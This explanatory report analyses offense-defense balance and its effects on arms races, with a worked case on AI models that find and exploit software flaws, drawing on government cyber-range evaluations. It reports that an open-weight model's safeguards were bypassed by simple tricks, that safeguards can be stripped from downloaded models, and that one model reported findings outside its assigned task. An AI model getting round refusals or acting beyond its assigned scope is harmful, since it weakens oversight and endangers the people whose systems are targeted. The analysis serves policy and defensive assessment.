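Small armies leave gaps, and as forces grow, the attacker can push more troops through them. Once the defender has half a division at every crossing, the attacker can't bring enough troops to any one crossing to break through. More spending helps the attacker at first only if success is measured by the number of troops that get through, because the share of the attacking force that gets through falls from 80 percent in the first row to zero in the last.

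Germany's invasion of France in 1940 is an example of an attacker exploiting a gap in defenses. The French had fortified part of their eastern border with the Maginot Line but didn't extend it along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defenders would have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources. Nobody can check this, and France might have spent the extra money on something else.

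The model also works for a search for unknown flaws in software. At first the two sides tend to find different flaws, but eventually the defender finds nearly all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe identify four conditions that together are enough to produce the pattern:

- A defender who fully covers a point can stop almost any attack there.
- With enough spending, the defender can fully cover every point.
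- At some lower level of spending, the attacker can find at least one point where its strength far exceeds the defender's.
- The attack achieves nothing if it fails everywhere, but something if it succeeds anywhere.

Missile defence probably fails to meet the second condition. Covering every path to a ship would take so many interceptors that they would get in one another's way and might destroy each other. Defensive drones might do better, because they can hover, coordinate their movements and attack several targets in turn. So larger swarms would probably help attackers at first and might eventually help defenders.

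A new technology can affect the balance between attackers and defenders by creating a new form of attack, by making existing forces more or less effective, or by giving both sides more of what they already have. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the third effect to become more important, because extra copies of software cost little and drones may become very cheap. An assessor should therefore ask both what one new weapon can do and what would happen if each side had ten times as much of what it already has.

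The models are more useful for suggesting the pattern than for predicting when the advantage will change sides. They cover only one round of fighting. Garfinkel and Dafoe relaxed several other assumptions, for example by allowing reinforcements in the invasion model, and found that the basic mechanism still held. But an assessor rarely knows how many "crossings" a real defender has to cover, so it is hard to tell whether a rivalry belongs in the second or fourth row of the table.

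### Costs and benefits as the actors see them

Attackers may still attack when the cost ratio favours the defender. *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Slayton, 2017) therefore compares the benefit of attacking minus its cost with the benefit of defending minus its cost.

She applies this approach to Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberattack that sabotaged Iran's nuclear enrichment facilities. Stuxnet probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and it delayed the nuclear programme by less than three months. The main expense was intelligence, because the attackers had to know how the plant's engineers controlled the pressure in their centrifuges. People seldom store such details on a computer, so getting them required human spies, who are expensive and take risks.

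Defence had the advantage in the Stuxnet case on cost alone, but Slayton also finds that each side valued the outcome at much more than it spent. Suppose the attack cost 10, the defence cost 2, and the attackers valued stopping Iran's nuclear programme at 500. Even a one in ten chance of success would have given them reason to attack, because the expected benefit was 50. Slayton therefore warns operators of power stations and other infrastructure not to relax just because an attack on them would be expensive.

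An ISSF review of her work suggests that the payoff may be more important to study than the costs. The reviewer contrasts the enormous Stuxnet operation with the fairly cheap security at the Iranian plant, which was not connected to outside networks. This is a fair criticism of generalising from the Stuxnet cost ratio, since few companies can disconnect their computers so completely.

Benefits are harder to estimate than costs because they are subjective. An assessor should estimate them from what the actors are likely to believe before they act, even if those beliefs turn out to be wrong. The attackers based their decision on the delay they hoped for, though they got three months or less.

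The balance between attackers and defenders can also vary by target for the same technology. In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, the longer article behind the policy brief, Slayton concludes that attackers' advantages decline when they target physical infrastructure instead of information networks. A tool that makes it easier to break into computers may therefore help someone steal a customer database much more than it helps them wreck a turbine.

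### When publication helps attackers

A developer can also change the balance by publishing knowledge. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the factors that determine whether a publication will be more useful to people who want to misuse a technology or to people trying to stop them.

To estimate how much attackers gain from a publication, the assessor asks what they would have known anyway, from their own research or from each other, and whether they could use what they read. Publication makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the Goldilocks zone. Who falls in this range depends on what the developer publishes. A scientific idea helps experts, while working code also helps people with less skill. A trained AI model is most useful to those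 who couldn't afford to train one.

For defenders, the assessor also asks what they already knew, what they could use, and how many more people would start working on a solution. Whether an effective fix exists and how quickly it can reach everyone who needs it are often the deciding factors.

An invented example shows how much the speed of the fix matters. Suppose 100 criminals know how to carry out a fraud, and each commits one a month. If nobody publishes the method, the banks will take five years to discover and stop it, allowing 6,000 frauds. Publication alerts the banks but also teaches the method to 300 more criminals. If the banks then stop the fraud in a month, there are only 400 cases. If they take two years, there are 9,600, and publication has done more harm than good. Publishing and not publishing lead to the same number of frauds if the banks take 15 months after publication.

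Software flaws often resemble the one-month case, because companies can write a patch in weeks and send it out over the internet. In other fields, fixes can take much longer. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. He said there was no simple and completely effective remedy except to replace the master-key system, which owners would have to do building by building. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where people expect researchers to disclose flaws.

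Some knowledge may create dangers that have no adequate fix. Publishing methods of enriching uranium in the 1960s would have made India and Pakistan better able to destroy each other's cities but hardly better able to protect them, because knowing how to build a centrifuge does not help anyone build a bunker. In biology, the prospects for defense vary more. Publishing research on how to make a virus is easier to justify if scientists can develop a treatment in reasonable time, but some viruses, including HIV, still have no vaccine. An assessor studying an AI model for biology should therefore find out which diseases the model could help someone spread and how quickly health services could respond to them.

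Shevlane and Dafoe think many misuses of AI are harder to fix than software flaws because they exploit ordinary social habits. For example, criminals have used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone. People can't easily stop recognising each other by voice, and a system to detect fake voices might have to monitor private calls and would sometimes flag real voices.

Defensive tools can also help attackers. Grover, an AI model that wrote fake news articles, was built partly to help detect such articles. When its developers discarded the articles their detector flagged, the rest were harder to detect. Anyone with a copy of the detector could do the same to choose which articles to publish.

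Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They support this with arguments and examples rather than measurements, so their conclusion is a reason to check each case instead of assuming that openness helps defenders.

Their method needs two changes before an assessor can use it to forecast a race. They tell researchers to ignore whether someone else will soon publish the same result, and to ask what they would want the whole field to do. This makes sense for setting a common rule, but a forecast has to include what others are likely to publish. They also leave out military instability, so the assessor must still work out how rival states would respond.

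### Factors that matter for AI models

*Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) gives a broader list of six factors for AI systems and illustrates them with AI that can both create and detect disinformation.

| Factor | What it covers | The disinformation example |
|---|---|---|
| Raw capability | How many subjects the system can handle, and how well | Medical knowledge helps people write convincing false health advice and helps others spot it |
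| Accessibility and control | Who can use the system, at what cost, and how precisely they can direct it | Detailed instructions let users imitate a particular writing style |
| Adaptability | How easily others can modify the system or transfer its abilities to another | Attackers can remove content filters, and defenders can update their detectors |
| Proliferation and release | How the developer distributes the system, and how easily it fits into other products | A developer can watch for misuse of an online service but not of a downloaded model |
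| Safeguards | Refusals of harmful requests, monitoring and audits | An unusual volume of requests may reveal a propaganda campaign |
| Social and political setting | International tensions and the strength of regulation | Propagandists have more reason to act during a tense election, while labelling rules can help readers |

The list is useful for finding what an assessment has missed, but it can't show on its own whether attackers or defenders gain more. Several factors help both sides, and the list gives no way to weigh them. For example, AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, can help scientists find new treatments but might also help someone design a harmful biological agent. Its capability alone does not show which use will matter more. Corsi and colleagues leave it to future research to find measurable indicators for each factor and simulate how the factors interact.

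They also treat society as a whole as the party that gains or loses. For a race, the assessor has to repeat the exercise for each rival, because the same AI model may protect a country with good regulators and endanger one without them. Shevlane and Dafoe's questions about whether a fix exists and whether it can spread are also worth adding, since the list has no separate entry for either.

Corsi and colleagues think attackers often have a natural advantage in AI because they can exploit one weakness with little planning, while defenders need to coordinate. This fits the upper rows of the invasion table, where the defender leaves gaps. The argument is less convincing where a defender has enough resources to cover everything.

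The last factor means that a race can change the balance as well as result from it. Corsi and colleagues suggest that tension between the United States and China could lead developers to put offensive uses ahead of safety. An estimate of the balance made under peaceful conditions may therefore no longer hold once the race is under way.

### Whether a technology has a balance at all

Some scholars doubt that anyone can say which side a technology favours. Slayton argues that the result depends on how skilled the organisations involved are and how hard their tasks are, so the balance between attack and defence is meaningful only for a specific operation between specific adversaries. She attributes most failures of cyber defence up to 2017 to poor management. A company that installs updates promptly and hires people to test its systems faces a different balance from one that does neither, even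 if both use the same software.

Drones raise the same difficulty. An army can use them to find an advancing tank or a dug-in gun, so they may help whichever side is better at hiding. Ukraine has used cheap commercial drones successfully, but they may not help every defender, and they may also help attackers.

The objection is a persuasive warning against broad labels, but technology still makes a difference. One common explanation for why the First World War lasted so long is that many European leaders failed to foresee how much machine guns and barbed wire would help defenders. Better-organised armies could reduce the effect of these weapons, but every army had to take them into account.

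Lohn asks how a technology will shift the balance between attackers and defenders, without first settling which side is ahead. He collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, and added 48 claims about its general character that Jervis and two colleagues had gathered. He then considered how AI might change each of them. He found that AI could help either side, and found no single answer for the whole field. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report on AI and cyber conflict, agrees that the advantage will vary from tool to tool, and adds that developers' decisions can help shape it.

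The missile example shows why a shift can be easier to estimate than a level. Suppose nobody knows whether an interceptor hits 40 or 60 percent of the time, but engineers are confident that a new sensor will halve its misses. With the same costs and the same 95 percent goal as before, the results are:

| Hit rate before the sensor | Ratio before | Hit rate after the sensor | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|
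| 40% | 4.8 to 1 | 70% | 2.4 to 1 |
| 60% | 3.2 to 1 | 80% | 1.6 to 1 |

The assessor can't tell whether the original ratio was 4.8 or 3.2, but the sensor halves it either way. The change a technology makes is therefore worth studying even when the starting point is in dispute.

The level of the ratio still matters for predicting a race. In both rows, the attacker can overcome the defence for less than the defender spends, so a rival that wants to keep its ability to attack has no reason to give up. If the ratio had started at 1.5, halving it would have brought it below 1 and changed the rival's best choice. An assessor should report the direction and rough size of the shift, and say separately whether it is likely to move the balance past a point where rivals would behave differently.

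### How a defensive technology can feed a race

A technology that helps defenders can still start a race if it makes its owner better able to attack. Missile defence can do this, because a system that would fail against a full attack may work against a weakened one. Suppose states A and B have 100 warheads each, and A builds 100 interceptors that each hit half the time. If B launches all its warheads, A can fire one interceptor at each, and about 50 warheads get through. But if A strikes first and destroys 80 of B's warheads, it can fire five interceptors at each of the remaining 20, and on average fewer than one gets through.

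The rival has good reason to see this shield as part of an attack. It could respond by building more missiles. If it had 500 warheads, a first strike that destroyed the same proportion would leave 100, and 50 of those would get through the shield.

Soviet negotiators made a similar threat about SDI. Kenneth Dam, the deputy secretary of state, noted in February 1985 that they were arguing as hard as they could that the programme would force them to build up their intercontinental missiles instead of reducing them. They had a motive to say so because they wanted to stop SDI. But Dam acknowledged in private that the programme was difficult to reconcile with Reagan's other aim of deep cuts in nuclear weapons, which suggests that he took the problem seriously.

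Nitze's cost test deals with part of this problem. If extra interceptors are cheaper than extra warheads, the rival can't profitably restore its position by building more of the same missile. It might still look for a way round the defences, such as a weapon that flies too low for the interceptors to reach, or it might attack the defences themselves. Nitze's requirement that defences be survivable was meant to make such an attack less attractive.

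Rivals may also mistake a defensive step for an offensive one. A government might break into another country's computers only to learn what attacks it is planning. Slayton points out that this differs from preparing an attack only in intent, which the other country can't see. If it assumes the worst, it may prepare an attack of its own.

A shift towards defence can increase military spending even if everyone understands it. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* describes a model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. States do best when defence has a strong advantage, because a small force is enough to deter an attack. When attackers have a strong advantage, war is likely but tends to be short and relatively cheap. States do worst in between, where they need large forces to deter each other and any war they fight is large. In this model, a technology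 that helps defenders can therefore leave both states worse off if it reduces a strong offensive advantage to a moderate one.

Defences can also set off a race among defenders. If one house on a street installs a burglar alarm, thieves may turn to the house next door, so the neighbours have to buy alarms to avoid becoming the easiest target. Defending the house in a way that stops the thieves altogether, such as by catching them, doesn't put this pressure on the neighbours.

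The developer of a defensive technology should therefore ask what its owner could safely do that was too dangerous before, and where attackers would go if the defence stopped them. The answers matter even if the developer plans to spread the technology widely, because some rivals will get it before others and may be able to attack without fear of retaliation.

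## A worked case, AI models that find software flaws

In April 2026, the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that can find flaws in software and work out how to break in through them. A flaw is a programming mistake that lets an outsider do something the program's makers didn't intend, such as read private files. The same model can help a company repair its products or help a thief rob the company. Anthropic expected attackers to have similar models eventually, so it gave Mythos Preview to trusted defenders first.

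This case suits a full assessment because researchers have measured several things that an assessor usually has to guess. The assessor should assess the ability to find software flaws rather than Anthropic's product, since OpenAI and several Chinese developers now have models with some version of that ability.

### What the models can do

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, built The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A model starts with a foothold inside the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to do this.

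AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. AISI later tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which also finished 3 of 10 runs, and a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished 6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version also completed a second network, which the earlier version had failed to complete. An assessment of one version can therefore go out of date while the product keeps the same name.

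Ten runs are too few to show which company's model was better, because three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent.

The larger limitation is that the network had no security staff and little defensive software, and a model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access.

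AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger protection and no deliberately planted route to a takeover. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two newer OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, counts 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

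The computers in this test had automatic protection, but there was still no security team to respond. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work, and a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than intended. The network was also small and used no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists these and other limits. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organisations on computer security, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

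### Who gains power

None of these tests measured uplift, because AISI had no comparison group like the one in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. An assessor can still say something about the starting points.

An intelligence agency already employs people who can spend 20 hours breaking into a network. A model would let it attack more networks at once, while a criminal group without such experts would gain the ability to break in at all. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) argue that a shortage of skilled people, not of vulnerable targets, has limited the number of attacks so far. If they are right, most of the extra attacks will come from groups that used to lack skilled staff.

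Running a model is cheap by comparison. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, a thief whose model succeeded one time in ten would spend an average of $1,680 per success, which might be worthwhile with hundreds of possible victims. On a guarded network, though, each failed run would give someone a chance to notice the attack.

### Why defenders might gain more

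Defenders can search their own code before anyone else sees it. Google used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a common database program, in time to correct it before the faulty version was released, so attackers never had a chance to use it.

A fix also carries over to every later copy of the program, so an attacker has to find another flaw. If programs never changed, defenders could eventually find nearly all the flaws, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. But most programs do change, and Murphy and Stone point out that both new features and repairs can introduce new flaws.

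Lohn adds that defenders design their own networks, can monitor them and outnumber the attackers. Searching for flaws is getting cheaper for them too. In November 2026, the Israeli company A Security tested models on web applications in which it had planted flaws. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight Chinese model, found 93 percent of them in each run at $0.81 per confirmed flaw, while the closed models cost between $9.54 and $31.85. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* cautions that these prices leave out part of the work and that a full search would cost more. Even at several times the price, a small software company or a small gang could afford a full search.

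### Why attackers might gain more

A fix protects only the people who install it. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Only 40 percent used a second check besides a password at login, and 19 percent had given staff any security training in the past year. Many organisations also depend on old programs that are hard to repair or replace.

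Some of this neglect has been reasonable. Suppose, to use invented figures, that breaking into a small firm takes $3,000 of a skilled criminal's time and brings in $1,000 on average. Criminals leave the firm alone, and it saves money by spending little on security. If a model cuts the cost of an attack to $200, the firm becomes worth attacking although nothing about it has changed. Murphy and Stone expect AI to have this effect on organisations that lag behind in security. They also note that such firms tend to increase their security spending sharply only after a successful attack.

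Criminals also have to consider the risk of arrest. Investigators have often identified attackers by traces they left, such as reused tools and the place they worked from. Attackers who have a model do most of the work might leave fewer such traces.

Mistakes usually harm defenders more than attackers. In A Security's test, DeepSeek's model reported findings outside its assigned task at least 4.5 percent of the time, compared with under 2.5 percent for the others. Such findings would hardly bother a thief, but a company that hired testers to examine one system would object strongly if they interfered with another. Similarly, a hospital can't install a repair that might stop its equipment from working.

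These arguments apply to different organisations. A large technology company that writes its own software and has a skilled security team can use the models to find flaws in that software early, but a small manufacturer with a ten-year-old server gains little from a model that finds flaws it has no staff to fix. In the short term, the models probably help both defenders who control their own code and attackers who choose neglected targets.

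### Whether fixes can spread before copies do

Giving defenders a head start helps only if they finish enough of the work before attackers catch up. A simple model of patching, or installing fixes, shows how much depends on speed. If half of the systems that are still vulnerable get the fix every *h* days, the share still exposed after *t* days is:

0.5^(*t*/*h*)

The table compares two illustrative rates, neither of which comes from a survey.

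| Time since the fix came out | Half patched every 90 days | Half patched every 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days (about 4 months) | 40% exposed | 6% exposed |
| 150 days | 31% exposed | 3% exposed |
| 210 days (about 7 months) | 20% exposed | Under 1% exposed |

The time available depends on the lag between closed and open-weight models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, found that two leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI describes this lag as preparation time for defenders, and 150 days falls within the 4 to 7 month range. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measured a later Chinese model, GLM-5.3, and put its lag towards the longer end of that range.

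But the lag depends on what an assessor counts as catching up. In July, CAISI (2026) published results from a joint test with AISI of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot later let others download the model. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 runs, about three months after Mythos Preview first did so. But on average it reached only step 17, about as far as Claude Opus 4.6, which was five months older. A defender who fears even one success should plan for a three-month lag, though five months better reflects typical performance.

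The patching model also rests on optimistic assumptions. It counts days from the release of a fix, but defenders first have to find the flaw and write the fix. If that takes 60 of the 150 days, 50 percent of systems are still exposed at the end under slow patching and 12.5 percent under fast patching. The model also assumes that everyone patches eventually. If a tenth of systems never get the fix, the share exposed after 150 days rises from 31 to 38 percent under slow patching and from 3 to 13 percent under fast patching. Faster patching doesn't protect those systems, which is why the NCSC advises organisations to take old systems offline if they can't maintain them.

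Even 3 percent can be too many for one organisation, because an attacker may need only one exposed computer. Suppose a company has 50 computers and each has a 3 percent chance of still being exposed. The chance that at least one is exposed is almost 80 percent, though it would be lower if the company updated them all together.

### When a fix shows attackers the flaw

The comparison with 150 days fails if attackers can learn about a flaw from its fix. Many developers publish code changes before the finished update reaches users, so anyone can study the changes to work out what was wrong.

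The Russian-language news report *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) describes how researchers at Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could attack web browsers. They gave the model a version of a browser and the code changes its developers had published since. The model produced a working attack on each of the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, within 12 to 48 hours and for about $1,000. The same approach failed on Google's Chrome, even after the researchers had spent about $100,000. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has since fixed a flaw that the attacks relied on.

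Two days after a fix comes out, 95 percent of all systems are still exposed if half of the remaining unpatched systems are patched every 30 days, and 98 percent if it takes 90 days. The difference between good and bad patching hardly matters that early. Shortening the time between publishing a change and delivering the update makes more sense, and the researchers recommended doing so.

They tested only two browsers, and the method failed on Chrome, so it doesn't work everywhere. But its success on Firefox is enough to change the assessment for that browser. Once attackers have a capable model, the time defenders have to fix a newly published flaw can shrink from months to a day or two. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that in December the NCSC advised dealing with flaws "within hours, not days". Most of the businesses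 in the British survey would have thought that excessive.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access

Anthropic limited access to the whole Mythos Preview model and, through Project Glasswing, let trusted defenders use it to search critical software for flaws. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's own account of the results, reports that defenders found more than 10,000. But by late September similarly capable models had arrived, including GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai).

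The count of 10,000 measures flaws found, and finding a flaw protects nobody until people install the fix. It is also unclear how many of these flaws attackers would have discovered. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, 163 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Even if every fix had come out on the day of the announcement, about 28 percent of systems would still have been exposed on 17 September at the slower illustrative rate, and 2 percent at the faster one.

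Fasano and colleagues also tested GLM-5.3's safeguards. Simple tricks bypassed them 64 to 100 percent of the time, while the same tricks failed against Anthropic's models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Zhipu AI and was partly testing its own product, so this comparison needs an independent check. The main point doesn't depend on the comparison, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards.

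OpenAI restricted features instead of the whole model. In September 2026, *Path to Astra* identified GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability in its own safety framework. OpenAI then began a general release, starting with selected customers. Its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, explains that the public version refuses advanced cyber requests and that a programme called Daybreak will give wider access with looser safeguards.

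OpenAI's approach lets far more people use the model for other work, but it relies on the refusals working even when users try to get around them. AISI's result on Zero Energy can't show whether they work, because AISI had turned the refusals off.

It is also unclear how much advantage either restriction preserved. The testing company Vals tested models on multi-step tasks in simulated company networks. DeepSeek's open-weight model completed 73 percent of them on average, while OpenAI's best cyber model, which only trusted partners can use, completed 81 percent. A Russian-language news report on the tests, the-geek.ru's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, suggests that access limits may work less well than developers expected. But the Vals tests gave the models instructions to follow, and a test that most good models can pass doesn't show how far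 ahead the best one is. On Zero Energy, the success rate of OpenAI's models rose from 0 to 100 percent within one generation.

Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports AISI's view that open-weight models may match that result in 2027. Adding AISI's estimated lag of 4 to 7 months to GPT-6 Astra's September release gives January to April 2027. AISI has warned that this estimate can't be used to predict how soon open-weight developers will repeat a sudden jump.

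### The race between attackers and defenders

Attackers and defenders were already racing over each newly disclosed flaw. Defenders hurry to install a fix because attackers might use the flaw, and attackers hurry because the fix will shut them out. Even a small lead can decide whether a break-in on a given computer succeeds.

The restricted release of Mythos Preview had two opposing effects on this race. It gave defenders several months to search with a model that most attackers didn't have, which should have reduced the number of flaws left to find. It also led defenders to produce many fixes in a short time, and attackers can study each published fix. The second effect grew once GLM-5.3 was available for download, because slow organisations now had more updates to install and less time to do it.

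The events of October 2026 fit this account but don't prove it. Developers disclosed so many critical flaws that some people called the month "Black October", and the Wall Street Journal reported that emergency response teams were under strain. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) thinks the strain may be a sign that the system is working, because more people are now repairing software. Disclosures could rise because defenders are finding more flaws, because attackers are, or both. To tell which, an assessor would need to know how many of the flaws attackers had used before a fix was available.

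An unrestricted release might have been worse for defenders, because attackers would have had the model on the first day. The restriction probably postponed some attacks, and it made installing fixes more urgent when the delay ended.

### The race between developers

Although access was restricted, Anthropic's announcement gave other developers a target, and they could use AISI's published scores to compare themselves with it.

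The timing suggests that the announcement didn't start the developers' race. GPT-5.5 performed about as well on The Last Ones as the first version of Mythos Preview, and AISI dates both models to April 2026. OpenAI could hardly have built GPT-5.5 in response within the month. The lag between open-weight and closed models had also begun to shrink by then. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro, also from April, trailed closed models by only five months on shorter cyber tasks.

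Developers have another reason to improve these abilities. Murphy and Stone point out that companies train models to write code because customers pay for it, and that a model that understands code well can find the mistakes in it. Anthropic's rivals would have wanted better coding models even if Anthropic had never mentioned security.

The restrictions may also have helped the makers of open-weight models, because a small security firm that Anthropic or OpenAI turns away can download a Chinese model without anyone's approval. Ryan Krishnan, the head of Vals, says the lower price also gives defenders a strong reason to choose open models. In his company's tests, an attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. If Anthropic and OpenAI lose customers this way, they will feel pressure to loosen their limits. OpenAI already planned to do so for users of Daybreak, though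 its aim may just have been to help defenders.

### The race between states

For governments, part of the benefit of finding flaws is an advantage over rivals, because a flaw in a common program can be a way into a rival's ministries. But a published fix protects users in every country, so an American company that repairs a browser protects Chinese officials who use it as well as American ones. The fix may also close a route that a spy agency was secretly using, and the agency will then want to find another. Defensive work can therefore lead some states to search harder for flaws, even if it makes ordinary users safer.

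Access to the models is less evenly shared. A government whose companies are not among the trusted defenders has to wait for fixes and can't see what else the developer's home country does with the model, so it has good reason to want a model of its own.

There is more evidence that states feel this pressure than that they have acted on it. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) calls on the United States to "create and sustain cyber overmatch" by speeding up its use of AI in both attack and defence. Booz Allen, a defence contractor, could profit from such a programme. The report also says that suspected Chinese actors had used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August. If so, somebody was using the technology for espionage, but not necessarily because of Mythos Preview. It also notes that Anthropic had described a large spying campaign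 run almost entirely by AI in the autumn of 2025, months before either restricted release.

Neither case shows a government changing a decision because a rival had gained access to a particular model. Some public statements suggest cooperation instead. On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when the UK takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and said he hoped for a global agreement (The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026)).

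## Forecasting how rivals will respond

By this stage an assessor knows which rivals have reason to react to a release, and needs to forecast what they will do and when. Formal race models don't help much with this, because they can't predict whether a company's main competitor will launch a product in June or in December. OpenAI tried to get forecasts of this kind before it released its language model GPT-4 in March 2023.

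### OpenAI's forecasts before GPT-4

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023) describes how OpenAI spent months before the launch looking for the worst things people could do with GPT-4, including whether it could help them make weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, released with the model, describes a smaller piece of work on what other developers would do, in only a few paragraphs.

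OpenAI worried that racing would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and shorten the time left before far more powerful AI systems arrive. It called this acceleration risk. Its charter already addressed the last stage of a race, promising that if another careful project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. The forecasts were about an ordinary product launch.

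OpenAI chose its forecasters by their record in forecasting competitions rather than by their job titles. Someone can know a great deal about AI and still be bad at estimating probabilities, whereas a long record shows whether the things a person calls 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time. But skill at competition questions, which usually have clear answers within months, may not carry over to predicting how a whole industry will react.

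The forecasters predicted how changes to the timing, publicity and commercial terms of GPT-4's launch would affect concrete indicators of acceleration. They expected less acceleration if OpenAI waited another six months or publicised the launch more quietly than it had GPT-3's in 2020. OpenAI published the direction of these two effects, but not their size or any probabilities. It didn't name the indicators or report a result for the commercial terms.

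It also added its own warning, based on the company's recent launches, that keeping quiet may not achieve much when a product gives people a new ability that is easy to use. The company probably had ChatGPT in mind. OpenAI presented it in November 2022 as a research preview, and users made it famous by posting what they had got it to do, which a developer can't control.

In a separate study of international stability, OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 would most likely affect other countries by increasing demand there for competing products. This differs from the security dilemma because a foreign company can respond without fearing OpenAI. It only needs customers who now want a chatbot that works well in their language or that their government allows.

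The same study lists many background conditions that can speed up AI development, including government innovation policies, informal alliances between states, and the unwritten know-how that scientists pass to one another. It also lists export control agreements, even though governments usually adopt these to slow a rival. Such agreements may speed up development because a country cut off from foreign products has more reason to build its own.

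OpenAI called its approach to forecasting acceleration experimental and said it was working on more reliable estimates.

### What OpenAI and its rivals did

OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, after six months of safety research, risk assessment and revisions. It cited acceleration risk as one reason for taking that time, but it did not add the further six months that the forecasters had considered. The launch was not especially quiet either, as the company demonstrated the model in a live broadcast and gave it to paying ChatGPT users the same day.

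| Date in 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 February | Google announces a chatbot, Bard |
| 7 February | Microsoft opens a limited preview of a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, and later reveals that it runs on GPT-4 |
| 14 March | OpenAI launches GPT-4, and Anthropic, which had held its chatbot Claude back the year before, opens it to customers |
| 16 March | The Chinese company Baidu presents Ernie Bot |
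| 21 March | Google lets people in the United States and Britain sign up for Bard |
| 10 May | Google announces a new language model, PaLM 2, and moves Bard to it |
| 6 December | Google announces Gemini, its main answer to GPT-4 |

Most of the rival releases around GPT-4's launch can't have been responses to it. Google announced Bard five weeks before the launch, and Baidu introduced Ernie Bot two days after it, which was too soon to have built a chatbot in response. Both companies were more plausibly reacting to ChatGPT or following their own plans. PaLM 2 came later, but Google announced it at its annual developers' conference in May. Gemini is the most likely to have been a response, though Google would probably have built a successor to PaLM 2 anyway.

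Ernie Bot fits the prediction about demand abroad, because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China and Baidu had a market to itself. But Chinese interest in chatbots had already risen sharply after ChatGPT's release, months before GPT-4, so Ernie Bot is weak evidence about what GPT-4 added.

These dates can't show whether the forecasters were right, because their claim compared a launch in March with one about six months later, and only the March launch took place. If OpenAI had waited until September, Google might have delayed PaLM 2 until the autumn or still announced it on the same day in May. OpenAI also didn't publish the probabilities, so outsiders can't score the forecasts for the March launch.

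### Questions that forecasters can answer

A forecasting question should name a rival, an act that outsiders can observe and a date, so that two honest people with the same evidence would have to answer it the same way. Whether GPT-4 "accelerated the race" is too vague, because they could look at the table above and disagree. The forecaster should give a separate probability for each release option.

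In early 2023, for example, an assessor at OpenAI could have asked a forecaster, "By 13 September 2023, will Google put a language model newer than PaLM into a chatbot that the American public can use?" The forecaster would answer twice, first assuming that GPT-4 comes out on 14 March and then assuming that it comes out on 14 September.

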